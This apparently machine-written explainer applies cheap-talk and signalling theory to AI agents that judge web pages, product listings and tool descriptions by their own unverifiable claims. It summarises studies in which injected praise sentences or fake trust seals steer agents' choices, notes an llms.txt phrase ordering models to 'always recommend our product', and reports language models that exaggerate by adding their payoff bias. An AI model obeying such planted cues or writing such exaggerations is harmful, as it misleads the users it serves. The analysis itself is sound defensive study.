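# When Unverifiable Claims by Web Content Can Inform an AI Agent

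## What it means for a page's claim to inform an agent

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for a person, such as searching the web, comparing products, booking travel or calling other software. Much of what an agent reads comes from someone with a stake in its choice. Shops write their own product listings, developers describe their own tools, and site owners describe their own sites. A *self-description* is a page's statement about its own quality, relevance, safety or purpose, and the agent often cannot check it before acting. Economists have studied the same problem between people since the 1970s, using models in which one party knows something, another has to decide, and the first may gain by distorting the truth. These models show when the second party should change its mind because of what it hears.

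Suppose a person asks an agent to buy a suitcase, and a listing calls its suitcase durable. Nobody can see durability in a photograph, and it may take years of travel to find out. Yu (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, treats product attributes in listings as facts that only the seller knows and the marketplace never observes. Sellers still have good reason to care about the wording. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added single sentences such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of two otherwise matched products, then raised that product's price until the AI shopper picked it only half the time. Six of these cues won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, and the premium needed to offset their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price.

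Software tools are a second case. Agents find tools in public directories, where each tool's developer writes its description. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools and added a sentence to one description that called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged its use whenever possible. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, then used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested newer but small OpenAI models and found that praise with no checkable content raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as a verifiable specification did.

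In the third case, a site calls itself authoritative in the hope that an AI system will cite it. Writing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it is called generative engine optimization (GEO). Microsoft (2026) found 31 real companies trying to get AI assistants to remember them as trusted or authoritative sources, which combines a claim with an instruction. Sounding authoritative does not always help. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested several methods, including rewriting documents in a more authoritative style, and found most of them largely ineffective at getting a document cited earlier.

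### Senders, receivers and beliefs

The page's owner is the *sender*, who knows the facts and makes the claim, and the agent is the *receiver*, which reads the claim and acts. In the standard model, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, the sender observes the state of the world (whether the suitcase will last, say) and chooses a *message*. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and takes an action that affects them both.

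Before reading, the receiver assigns a probability to each possible state, its *prior belief*. After reading, it holds a *posterior belief*, which follows from the prior by Bayes' rule. Suppose a share *p* of all pages are sound, meaning that they will serve the user as described. Suppose also that a share *s* of the sound pages carry a certain claim, and a share *u* of the unsound ones. The probability that a page with the claim is sound is then

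*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

If *s* equals *u*, both cancel and the posterior is simply *p*. An *informative claim* is one for which they differ.

What could keep *s* and *u* apart depends on the kind of message. *Cheap talk* costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked. The term refers only to direct costs. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that talk still affects money and effort once somebody responds to it.

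A *costly signal* is an act that is less costly or more worthwhile for a sender whose claim is true than for one whose claim is false. In the standard example, from the economist Michael Spence, an able worker gets more education than a less able worker would be willing to get. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) applies this idea to AI traders. Sellers can announce any quality they like, which is cheap talk, but they can also attach a warrant backed by money in escrow. Buyers can challenge a warranted purchase that falls short of the seller's claim. In the equilibrium the paper derives, the warrant separates truthful claims from deceptive ones.

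*Hard evidence* is information the receiver can check, so a sender can withhold it but not fake it. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, models this with a penalty for false statements so large that no sender would make one. Real messages often mix the kinds. *Verification Required* (2026) studies exchanges between language models in which a message combines soft claims with claims that the reader can test with a tool, at a price. The category of a single word, such as "durable", can also depend on its context. On an anonymous marketplace, it is cheap talk. Next to a ten-year replacement guarantee, it is part of a costly signal, because a seller of bad suitcases would find the guarantee expensive to honour. It becomes hard evidence when it is backed by a laboratory report that the agent can look up.

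### An agent that must accept or decline

Let an agent meet pages one at a time. It gains 1 by using a sound page, loses *L* by using an unsound one, and gets 0 by declining. If *x* is the unsound share among pages that look alike to the agent, accepting one of them yields on average

(1 − *x*) − *xL* = 1 − *x*(1 + *L*).

This is at least zero only if *x* is at most 1/(1 + *L*). If an agent loses as much from an unsound page as it gains from a sound one, it can tolerate at most one unsound page in two. If the loss is nine times the gain, it can tolerate at most one in ten.

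*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses a persuasion game with the same structure. The seller earns 1 from any sale, regardless of quality. The buyer gains from buying a high-quality product, loses from buying a low-quality one, and gets 0 from not buying.

If *L* = 2, the agent accepts only when at most a third of the pages are unsound. If 60% of pages are sound, then 40% are unsound, and accepting a page at random would yield 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Without other information, the agent declines every page, including the 60% that would have served its user well.

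Suppose next that every page carries the claim "this page is sound". As before, 60% of the pages with the claim are sound, so the agent learns nothing from it and still declines.

The claim becomes useful if all the sound pages carry it but only half of the unsound ones do. Out of 100 pages, 60 sound and 20 unsound ones then carry it, so 25% of the pages that carry it are unsound. That is below the limit of a third, so the agent accepts these pages. It gains 60 from the sound ones and loses 40 on the unsound ones, a net gain of 20. It declines the 20 silent pages and gets nothing from them. Without the claim it would have earned zero, so the claim is worth 0.2 per page met.

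The *value of a claim* is how much more the agent earns by responding to the claim in the best way than it would have earned without the claim. The table varies the share of unsound pages that carry the claim and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

| Unsound pages with the claim | Claimants per 100 pages | Sound share of claimants | Best response to the claim | Value per page met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
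| 100% | 100 | 60% | decline | 0 |
| 90% | 96 | 62.5% | decline | 0 |
| 75% | 90 | 66.7% | indifferent | 0 |
| 50% | 80 | 75% | accept | 0.2 |
| 25% | 70 | 85.7% | accept | 0.4 |
| 0% | 60 | 100% | accept | 0.6 |

At 90% the claim is informative, but it moves the agent's belief only from 60% to 62.5%, which is too little to change what the agent does. The agent should accept a claimant when *s*/*u*, the claim's rate among sound pages divided by its rate among unsound ones, is at least *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 4/3 here. A larger possible loss or a worse pool of pages raises the required ratio, so a claim that is good enough for choosing a weather tool can be far too weak for choosing where to send a deposit.

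The absence of a claim can also be useful to the agent. If 80% of pages were sound, the agent would accept them all without reading anything and earn 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 per page. If the claim appeared on every sound page and half of the unsound ones, the agent would still accept pages with the claim but reject those without it, earning 0.6 per page.

### Who makes the claim, and how it is worded

These calculations don't depend on what the claim says. The agent needs to know how common sound pages are and how often sound and unsound pages make the claim, neither of which appears on the page. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. An employer who knew the code would learn as much as from plain English. Sobel states the general result that swapping the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk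 game produces another equilibrium, provided the receiver reinterprets them to match.

A reassuring phrase can therefore make a page less likely to be sound. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake shop that posed as the supermarket chain ALDI and displayed the words "Trusted Store" with four certifications that had no issuer. If 30% of sound pages and 60% of unsound ones displayed such seals, then in the pool of 60 sound and 40 unsound pages, the seal would appear on 18 sound and 24 unsound ones. A page with the seal would have only a 43% probability of being sound. Of the 58 pages without it, 42 would be sound, or 72%, which is just high enough for the agent to accept them.

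In the tool experiment of Faghih and colleagues, the two tools were identical and the researchers chose which one got the extra sentence, so the sentence carried no information about which tool was better. The sevenfold shift in use was a response to wording. The models had no information about how the sentence got there, and some shift would be reasonable if developers of good tools wrote such sentences more often than developers of bad ones. But the sentence itself cannot establish that they do.

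### Why ignoring cheap talk is always an equilibrium

So far we have assumed the shares of claimants. In practice, owners choose what to write based partly on how they expect agents to respond. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each the best reply to the other, with beliefs that follow from them by Bayes' rule. In a *separating* equilibrium, different kinds of sender behave differently, so the receiver can tell them apart, while in a *pooling* equilibrium they behave alike.

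The pattern that was worth 0.2 fails this test if making a claim takes no effort or expense and every owner wants their page to be chosen. The agent declines unsound pages that make no claim, so their owners could get them accepted by adding one sentence. The pattern lasts only if something deters them, such as the effort or expense of making the claim, a later penalty, the risk that the agent will spend resources to check, or an interest they share with the user.

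Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, whatever the parties want. In it, the agent ignores what owners write and acts on its prior belief alone. Owners get the same treatment whatever they write, so they have no reason to prefer one message to another and may all write the same thing or pick their words at random. Their words are then unrelated to the facts, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent's belief unchanged, and ignoring the words is its best reply. If an owner sends a message that nobody was expected to send, Bayes' rule does not determine a belief, and the agent is free to keep its prior there too. In the example, the agent declines every page and earns zero.

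Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *Toolflation*. They built a market of ten real data tools for Amazon. Buyer agents saw only the tools' descriptions, which seller agents rewrote over many rounds with the sole instruction to get chosen more often. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the sellers, they copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions. The buyers had to pick one, and mostly took whichever came first in a shuffled list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random. With the four other seller models, the descriptions stayed distinct and buyers did about as well as before, so claims that sellers can make freely do not always end in babbling.

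Babbling can be an equilibrium even where it makes little sense. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally wants the demanding job only if her ability is high, and her employer wants to place her the same way, so she has no reason to lie. Yet if the employer ignores what she says, it always gives her the easy job, because that is the better choice when high and low ability are equally likely. Both are then worse off on average than if she had spoken and been believed. Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd between people who share a language. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. An agent can ask the same question about a listing, and the answer depends on how closely the owner's interests align with the user's. The alignment need not be perfect. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed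 in 1982 that a sender who wants to exaggerate only a little can still be believed if the claim is vague enough.

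## Cheap talk when page and agent partly agree

Suppose an agent is booking a hotel whose true quality *q* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The owner knows *q*. The agent reads the owner's page, forms an estimate *a* of the quality, and uses it to decide how much a night there is worth to the user. An accurate estimate serves the user best. The owner wants a somewhat higher estimate, *q* + *b*, where *b* is called the *bias*. A higher estimate supports a higher price, but if it is far too high, disappointed guests demand refunds and leave bad reviews.

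This is the simplest version of the model Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Each side's loss is the squared distance from its ideal estimate, so the agent loses (*a* − *q*)² and the owner loses (*a* − *q* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*. The page's claims are cheap talk.

### Why exact scores fail and rough ones can survive

Let *b* be 0.12, or 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, and suppose the agent believes whatever score the page gives. The owner of a 7.5 hotel will then write 8.7 and get the estimate they want. An agent that expects this will subtract 1.2 points from every score, and the owner will respond by writing 9.9. The owner can add back whatever the agent subtracts, so pages don't report their exact quality in any equilibrium.

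The page can still convey something, because a claim can have meaning without having a precise one, as Farrell and Rabin point out. Suppose the agent only ever arrives at one of a few estimates. The page's owner can then no longer exaggerate slightly, because any exaggeration that changes the agent's estimate would raise it at least to the next one up, which may be higher than the owner wants.

To find how far apart the agent's estimates must be, suppose the claims in use divide the scale into intervals, and each claim reveals only which interval the hotel is in. The agent's best estimate is then the middle of that interval. Consider the owner of a hotel exactly on the boundary *t* between two neighbouring intervals. If this owner preferred the upper claim, owners just below *t* would also prefer it and make that claim, so *t* would not be the boundary. The owner at *t* must therefore be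 indifferent between the two claims, so their ideal estimate, *t* + *b*, lies halfway between the two estimates the claims produce.

Call the length of the lower interval *k* and that of the upper one *m*. The two estimates are *t* − *k*/2 and *t* + *m*/2, and the point halfway between them is *t* + (*m* − *k*)/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives

*m* = *k* + 4*b*.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *k*, their lengths add up to

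*Nk* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

The lowest interval must have positive length, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals therefore require *b* to be less than 1/4. When *b* is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium, so an owner who wants the agent to overestimate the hotel by 2.5 points out of ten cannot convey any information to it through cheap talk.

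| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Agent's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The intervals widen towards the top of the scale because owners exaggerate. With a bias of 0.04, owners make the same claim for every value above 0.51 and divide the values below it among three claims. The agent therefore learns more from a low claim than from a high one.

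Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions than squared errors and equally likely values. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected an error in their proof that didn't affect the theorem. Wolitzky explains why the number of intervals must be finite. At a boundary, the owner's and the agent's ideal estimates both lie between the estimates for the two neighboring intervals, so those estimates must be at least as far apart as the ideals. Even a tiny bias therefore rules out a continuous scale.

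Facts that come in large steps are easier to convey. To adapt an example from Wolitzky, suppose *q* can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the bias is 0.12. An owner whose *q* is 0.25 wants an estimate of 0.37. Telling the truth produces an estimate of 0.25, which is 0.12 too low, while claiming the next step up produces 0.5, which is 0.13 too high. The truth gets the owner slightly closer, so every page can state its exact step. Wolitzky shows that full honesty breaks down with a bias of 3/16.

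### A bias of 0.12, worked through

On the continuous scale, a bias of 0.12 allows two intervals. The upper interval is 0.48 longer than the lower one, so the boundary lies at 0.26. The agent's two estimates are the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. The owner of a hotel on the boundary wants an estimate of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each midpoint. The owner of a hotel at 0.20 wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, and so claims the lower category. The owner of a hotel at 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, and so claims the higher one.

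If an interval has length *k*, guessing its midpoint gives an average squared error of *k*²/12, and a hotel falls in that interval with probability *k*. The agent's overall expected error is therefore

(0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 ≈ 0.035.

Without any message from the page, the agent would guess 0.5 and have an expected error of 1/12, or about 0.083. A message that picks one of two vague categories removes more than half of that error. A mildly biased page can credibly say "basic" or "better than basic", but not "8.7 out of 10".

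The owner gains from this too. An owner's expected loss is the agent's error plus *b*², so it falls from 0.098 under babbling to 0.050 with two categories. It would fall to 0.014 if the agent learned the exact truth. Before knowing how good the hotel will turn out to be, the owner would therefore prefer to commit to complete honesty, but cheap talk provides no way to do so.

The meaning of a phrase depends on the sender's bias. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) make this point about a sender who can only say "High" or "Low" in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments. If the hotel owner's bias were 0.20 instead of 0.12, "better than basic" would cover everything above 0.10, and the agent should estimate 0.55 instead of 0.63. An agent should therefore arrive at different estimates when it reads the same phrase on a hotel's own site and on a less biased directory.

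### Farrell and Rabin's tests

Farrell and Rabin turn this reasoning into two questions that a listener can ask about any statement. If it is true, would the speaker want me to believe it? If it is false, might the speaker still want me to believe it? A statement is *self-signaling* if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

Suppose a developer pays for the computing behind every call to a software tool, and the tool's description says that it handles only US addresses. The developer wants agents to believe this if it is true, because failed calls cost money, but not if it is false, because it would turn good customers away. The agent can therefore believe the description without checking it. It can't do the same with a hotel's claim to be "8.7 out of 10", because the owner of a 7.5 hotel would also like the agent to believe that. "Better than basic" is credible as long as the agent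 responds with 0.63, which is too high to tempt the owner of a basic hotel. If an owner wants to be chosen whatever the facts, no favourable statement is credible.

Online sellers seem to send self-signaling messages through their list prices. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round prices to show that they will accept less to sell quickly. A patient seller doesn't want to look hurried, because offers would drop, so the signal can stay informative even though any seller can type a round number.

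For statements about what the speaker will do, Farrell and Rabin also ask whether the speaker would want to follow through if the listener believed the statement. If so, they call it *self-committing*. In their example, Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to, and once she thinks he will be there, she wants to go there too. A shop's notice that it will stay open until nine tonight is similar, because if agents send customers at half past eight, the shop has a reason to be open. A promise to refund unhappy customers fails the test unless something else enforces it, since an owner who already has the money would rather keep it.

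### Choosing among equilibria

When the bias is 0.12, the two-category pattern is an equilibrium, but so is babbling. The page's text does not determine which equilibrium holds. Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals, partly because both sides expect to do better in it.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, offer a more formal reason. An equilibrium passes their test if the sender with the worst facts would not prefer to reveal them, supposing that were possible. As Wolitzky explains it, a sender with a motive to exaggerate is easy to believe when it confesses to being the worst. Under babbling, the owner of a hotel at 0 gets an estimate of 0.5. The owner's ideal is 0.12, so confessing and getting 0 would be better, and babbling fails. With two categories, the same owner gets 0.13, which is close enough to the ideal that the owner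 would not confess. In the hotel example, and more generally under a common technical condition, only the equilibrium with the most categories passes. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach a single informative equilibrium by a different method. They consider only senders who make higher claims when the facts are better and receivers who respond to higher claims with higher estimates, and show that repeated best responses converge to that equilibrium.

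The economist Joseph Farrell proposed a different criterion, which rejects an equilibrium if some group of senders could break away from it with a new statement, such as "my quality is in this range". All senders in that range, and no others, must want the receiver to believe the statement. Blume and colleagues report that in Crawford and Sobel's model, this test rejects every equilibrium whenever an informative one exists.

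In the hotel example, suppose that a few owners start to claim "top 40%" and the agent believes them, estimating their quality at about 0.80. Owners above roughly 0.59 prefer this to the 0.63 they get from "better than basic", and owners below don't, so the new claim looks credible. But once the owners above 0.59 switch, "better than basic" covers only 0.26 to 0.59, and its midpoint drops to 0.43. The owner of a hotel at 0.25, who wants an estimate of 0.37, now prefers that category to "basic". Owners from about 0.49 up also start to claim "top 40%". Both claims then cover worse hotels than the agent assumed, so they are no longer credible.

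The theory therefore sets an upper limit on the number of categories more reliably than it predicts the actual number. With a bias of 0.12, no equilibrium has more than two categories, but a market might settle on only one or never settle.

### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003) tested the model on students, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their paper, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, is the working version of a 2006 article. In each round, the sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned the most by matching the secret number, and senders earned the most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a fixed amount (0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4). Everyone knew the payoffs, and no pair met twice.

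The results matched the main prediction that as the bias grew, messages would follow the secret number less closely and receivers would rely on them less. But for every bias above 0.5, messages were more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows. Cai and Wang call this overcommunication.

| Sender's bias | Correlation of number and message: predicted | Actual | Correlation of message and choice: predicted | Actual |
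|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

With a bias of 4, only babbling is an equilibrium, so receivers should have ignored the message and chosen 5. That would have earned them about 72 points per round on average. They earned 66, while senders earned 37 instead of the predicted 29. The messages did contain information, but receivers lost points by taking them too literally. When the message was "5", for example, the secret number averaged 3.25, and 44% of the time it was 1. A receiver who had learned to read "5" as "probably about 3" could have done better than one who ignored it.

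Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of their subjects into types. Some senders told the truth, and some receivers believed what they read. Other senders expected to be believed, so they named the number they wanted the receiver to choose. Other receivers expected senders to do this and subtracted the bias.

Overcommunication is common, though how much occurs depends on the game. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, found it again, but play came closer to equilibrium in a simplified version with three possible states. Blume and colleagues describe an earlier market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, in which sellers could say anything about an asset's quality and theory predicted that talk would change nothing. Buyers often believed the sellers' optimistic statements and paid more than the asset was worth to them.

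The effect of experience also varies between experiments. Cai and Wang saw no clear learning over 31 rounds. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private preferences competed to influence one receiver. These senders also overcommunicated by exaggerating, but the exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down. That setting is closer to a search page of rival listings. Most of these games still differ from web pages because a page's owner can write anything, whereas *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* points out that laboratory senders usually choose from a short list of messages that restate the hidden number.

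### Language models as senders

Owners increasingly let language models write their pages, so it matters how models behave as senders. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight models into Crawford and Sobel's game and logged 39,569 calls. Four were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Each prompt included the true value to six decimal places, the bias, the sender's payoff formula and a request for one short message.

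The researchers measured how much the messages revealed about the true value on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (which twentieth of the range it falls in). They left Llama-3.3-70B out of the averages because it broke the required format too often.

| Bias *b* | Most that equilibrium allows | What the models revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
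| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

At zero bias, every model reported the exact truth. As the bias grew, the models kept reporting a number, equal to the truth plus the bias, rather than switching to vague categories. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports lay within 0.002 of that sum. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff or stressed accuracy and honesty.

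This is how Cai and Wang's second type of sender behaves, and it is the best strategy against a receiver who takes numbers literally. Hasani Balyani and colleagues instead scored the messages with a statistical receiver, fitted to pairs of messages and true values, which learned to subtract the bias. Against that receiver, exaggerating worked no better or worse for the sender than telling the plain truth, and both beat the equilibrium strategy. At a bias of 0.12, a sender loses 0.014 on average if the receiver infers the true value exactly, and 0.050 if the sender uses the two equilibrium categories.

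The reasoning models could produce those categories when prompted. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, they stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older models practically never did. The reasoning models may partly have been recalling the formula, which is standard and probably appears in training data. When the researchers gave an impossibly high number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly used the correct ones instead, in 9% to 35% of its messages. Using the intervals usually made the sender worse off, so the experiment can't show what these models would do when being vague benefits the sender.

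A model-written score can be far more informative to an agent than equilibrium theory suggests. If the agent knows that the writer adds 0.12, it can subtract that from a score of 0.72 and recover the true value of 0.60. The score can still be useful when the agent is unsure how much the writer adds. If half of all pages add 0.12 and half add nothing, a score of 0.72 means the true value is either 0.60 or 0.72. An agent that estimates 0.66 is off by only 0.06, which is still much more accurate than two rough categories would allow.

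But the models in this experiment had no income at stake. Each had a payoff formula, a bias stated in its prompt and one message to send, and could not see how the receiver reacted. A real hotel owner can change the model's instructions after seeing how agents respond. Once agents subtract 0.12, the owner can tell the model to add 0.24. For a hotel at 0.60, the model then advertises 0.84, and the agent subtracts 0.12 to get 0.72, the estimate the owner wanted.

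## When every page wants to be chosen

The hotel owner with a bias of 0.12 had a reason to limit the exaggeration, because an estimate far above the truth would bring refunds and bad reviews. Many sellers have no such reason. A shop that earns the same margin on a flimsy suitcase as on a sturdy one wants the sale either way, and a developer who earns a fee each time an agent calls a tool wants the call whether or not the tool works well. Economists call such motives *state-independent* because what the sender wants does not vary with the facts.

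Suppose such a shop can write one of two sentences, and agents buy 70% of the time after reading the first but only 40% of the time after reading the second. Every shop will write the first, whatever it sells. Wolitzky notes that in any equilibrium, this kind of sender must be indifferent among all the messages it sends, so each must lead to a sale equally often. If each page offers only one thing, the agent therefore accepts sound and unsound pages at the same rate. In the earlier pool of 60 sound and 40 unsound pages, accepting both kinds equally often would lose on average, so the agent declines them all, and a lone claim of quality is of no use to it.

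### The keywords tag and llms.txt

Search engines ran into this problem early. The keywords meta tag is a line in a page's code, normally hidden from visitors, where the owner can list what the page is about. Google (2009) announced that its web search ignored the tag completely and had done so for years. About a decade earlier, when search engines judged pages only by their content, owners had stuffed the tag with words that were often irrelevant. In Google's example, Bob copies some of Alice's keywords and her firm's name into his own tag, but Alice needn't worry because Google doesn't use the tag.

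Google still sometimes showed a page owner's description tag as the text under a search result, though it gave the tag no weight in ranking. Its Search Appliance, a product for searching within an organisation, could also match keyword tags. Google did not explain the difference, but people who label documents for their colleagues have little to gain from mislabelling them.

In 2025, John Mueller of Google compared llms.txt to the keywords meta tag, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google Says LLMs.Txt Comparable To Keywords Meta Tag*. A site's owner can use an llms.txt file to give language models a summary of the site and a list of its main pages. Mueller wrote that the file contains what the owner claims the site is about, and that a system that has to check the claim might as well go straight to the site.

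Search Engine Journal's *Google's Mueller Says llms.txt Can't Help LLMs Differentiate Sites* describes a more general point Mueller made in June 2026. Any owner can write in their llms.txt file that their site is the best, so a language model can't use the file to choose between sites. Accurate files don't help either, because they look like all the others. Mueller did see a use for the file once an agent has picked a site, for example to buy a photograph, and needs to know how to complete the purchase. The owner and the user then both want the purchase to go through, so the owner has no reason to give wrong directions, but may still steer the agent towards a more expensive print.

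Search Engine Land's *No, llms.txt is not the 'new meta keywords'* objected that llms.txt is no easier to game than most of what search marketers already do. That may well be true, but it gives an agent no reason to prefer one site to another.

Google Search still ignores llms.txt files. Google's guide for site owners lists them among the things a site doesn't need, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: LLMS.txt Files Won't Help Or Hurt Your Search Rankings* quotes a note Google added in June 2026 saying that they neither harm nor help a site's ranking. But in May 2026 Chrome's site-testing tool, Lighthouse, began to check for the file in an experimental category for agents that browse, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's llms.txt Guidance Depends On Which Product You Ask*. The difference between Search and Lighthouse matches Mueller's distinction between choosing a site and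 using one.

The format is still developing. A second version, which Southern (2026) describes in *Llms.txt V2 Adds Formal Markdown Linking For AI Agents*, helps agents find plain-text versions of pages. In November, *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) counted the file on 7,588 (28%) of the 26,886 software providers' sites that responded.

Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. Of these, 68% were produced from templates and 2.5% advertised a web domain for sale. Only 102 contained promotional orders such as "always recommend our product", though the search relied on set phrases and will have missed some. The low number is weak evidence of owners' honesty, because software writes most of the files and owners gain little from boasting in them if no one reads them. Common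 Crawl cites a study by the marketing firm Ahrefs in which 97% of the files it found had never been requested.

### Claims of fit

An owner who is eager to sell may still not want to sell to the wrong customer. Suppose an agent is buying scissors for a left-handed user, and a shop earns a margin of 10 on each pair. Some users who get the wrong kind will return them. A return costs the shop 20, because it loses the margin and pays another 10 for postage and repacking.

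If 60% of disappointed users return their scissors, selling right-handed scissors to a left-handed user has an expected refund cost of 12, and the shop loses 2 on average. It therefore has no reason to write "for left-handed users" unless that is true. If only 40% return them, the expected refund cost is 8, and the shop gains 2 on average from each mismatched sale. Every shop will then make the claim, so it won't change the agent's prior belief.

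The claim is still cheap talk in both cases, because nobody punishes the shop for a false claim and a refund would cost it just as much if it had written nothing. An agent that always returns unsuitable goods makes such claims more reliable, provided shops expect it to. In principle, this would also make claims about quality more reliable, but buyers rarely return a suitcase that breaks in its third year.

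A claim of fit can also be credible because it drives other customers away. Suppose all visitors see the same page, 90 out of 100 are right-handed, and everyone buys if the page says the scissors suit them. Let the expected refund cost be 8, which was too low to keep the shop honest before. A seller of right-handed scissors earns 900 by describing them correctly and only 20 by calling them left-handed, so it has no reason to lie. But a seller of left-handed scissors earns 100 by describing them correctly and 180 by calling them right-handed. A claim to serve a small group is therefore easier to believe than a claim to serve a large one. This protection disappears if the owner can write "suits either hand" or show each agent a different page.

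### Comparative claims

Suppose a shop sells two suitcases, A and B, and earns the same on each. The values to the user of A, B, and the user's best alternative are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The shop doesn't know the value of the alternative. The agent therefore buys with a probability equal to the estimated value of the better suitcase.

If the shop gives no information, both estimates are 1/2, and so is the chance of a sale. If it truthfully says which suitcase is better, the estimate for that one rises to 2/3, the average of the higher of two such values, and the other drops to 1/3. The chance of a sale is then 2/3 whichever suitcase the shop names, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong one. The shop can therefore credibly praise one suitcase at the expense of the other, though it can't credibly say that both are excellent.

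This example comes from *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010), which also shows that the two options need not be equally attractive to the sender. Take a software service with a price score and a support score, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose 80% of users care only about price and 20% only about support, and each user's agent subscribes with a probability equal to its estimate of the score its user cares about. If "stronger on price than on support" simply meant that the price score was higher, that claim would win 60% of visitors and the opposite claim would win 40%, so every provider would claim to be stronger on price.

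The two claims can still inform the agent if the boundary between them moves. Each possible service is a point in a square, with price on the horizontal axis and support on the vertical axis. A line through the centre separates the services that make one claim from those that make the other. Rotating the line 180 degrees swaps the two groups, so the claim that used to win more users now wins fewer. At some angle in between, the two claims must win equally many users.

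Here that happens when the line rises by 0.36 for each unit of price. Services below the line claim to be stronger on price, and the agent estimates their scores at 0.56 for price and 0.26 for support. For services above it, the estimates are 0.44 and 0.74. A service wins half of all visitors with either claim. Claiming to be "stronger on price" raises the price estimate only slightly and lowers the support estimate a lot, which is why the agent can believe it.

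Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an informative equilibrium exists for any such weights and almost any prior beliefs, provided three conditions hold. The sender must know about at least two things that matter to the receiver. The sender's preferences must not depend on the facts. And the receiver must know those preferences, or it can't tell where the boundary lies. An agent that doesn't know whether a provider cares more about its reputation for price or for support can't interpret the claim precisely.

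The owner does not always benefit from making a claim. The shop with two suitcases sells more, because the agent needs to like only one of them. The software provider sells as much as before, but to users it suits better. Some owners do worse. Suppose a service needs approval from a finance team that looks only at price and a security team that looks only at support, and each approves with a probability equal to its estimate. With no claim, the chance that both approve is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. If the service's owner says which score is higher, the chance falls to 2/3 × 1/3, or 22%. The owner would therefore rather say nothing, and Wolitzky doubts that an equilibrium in which it has to speak is reasonable.

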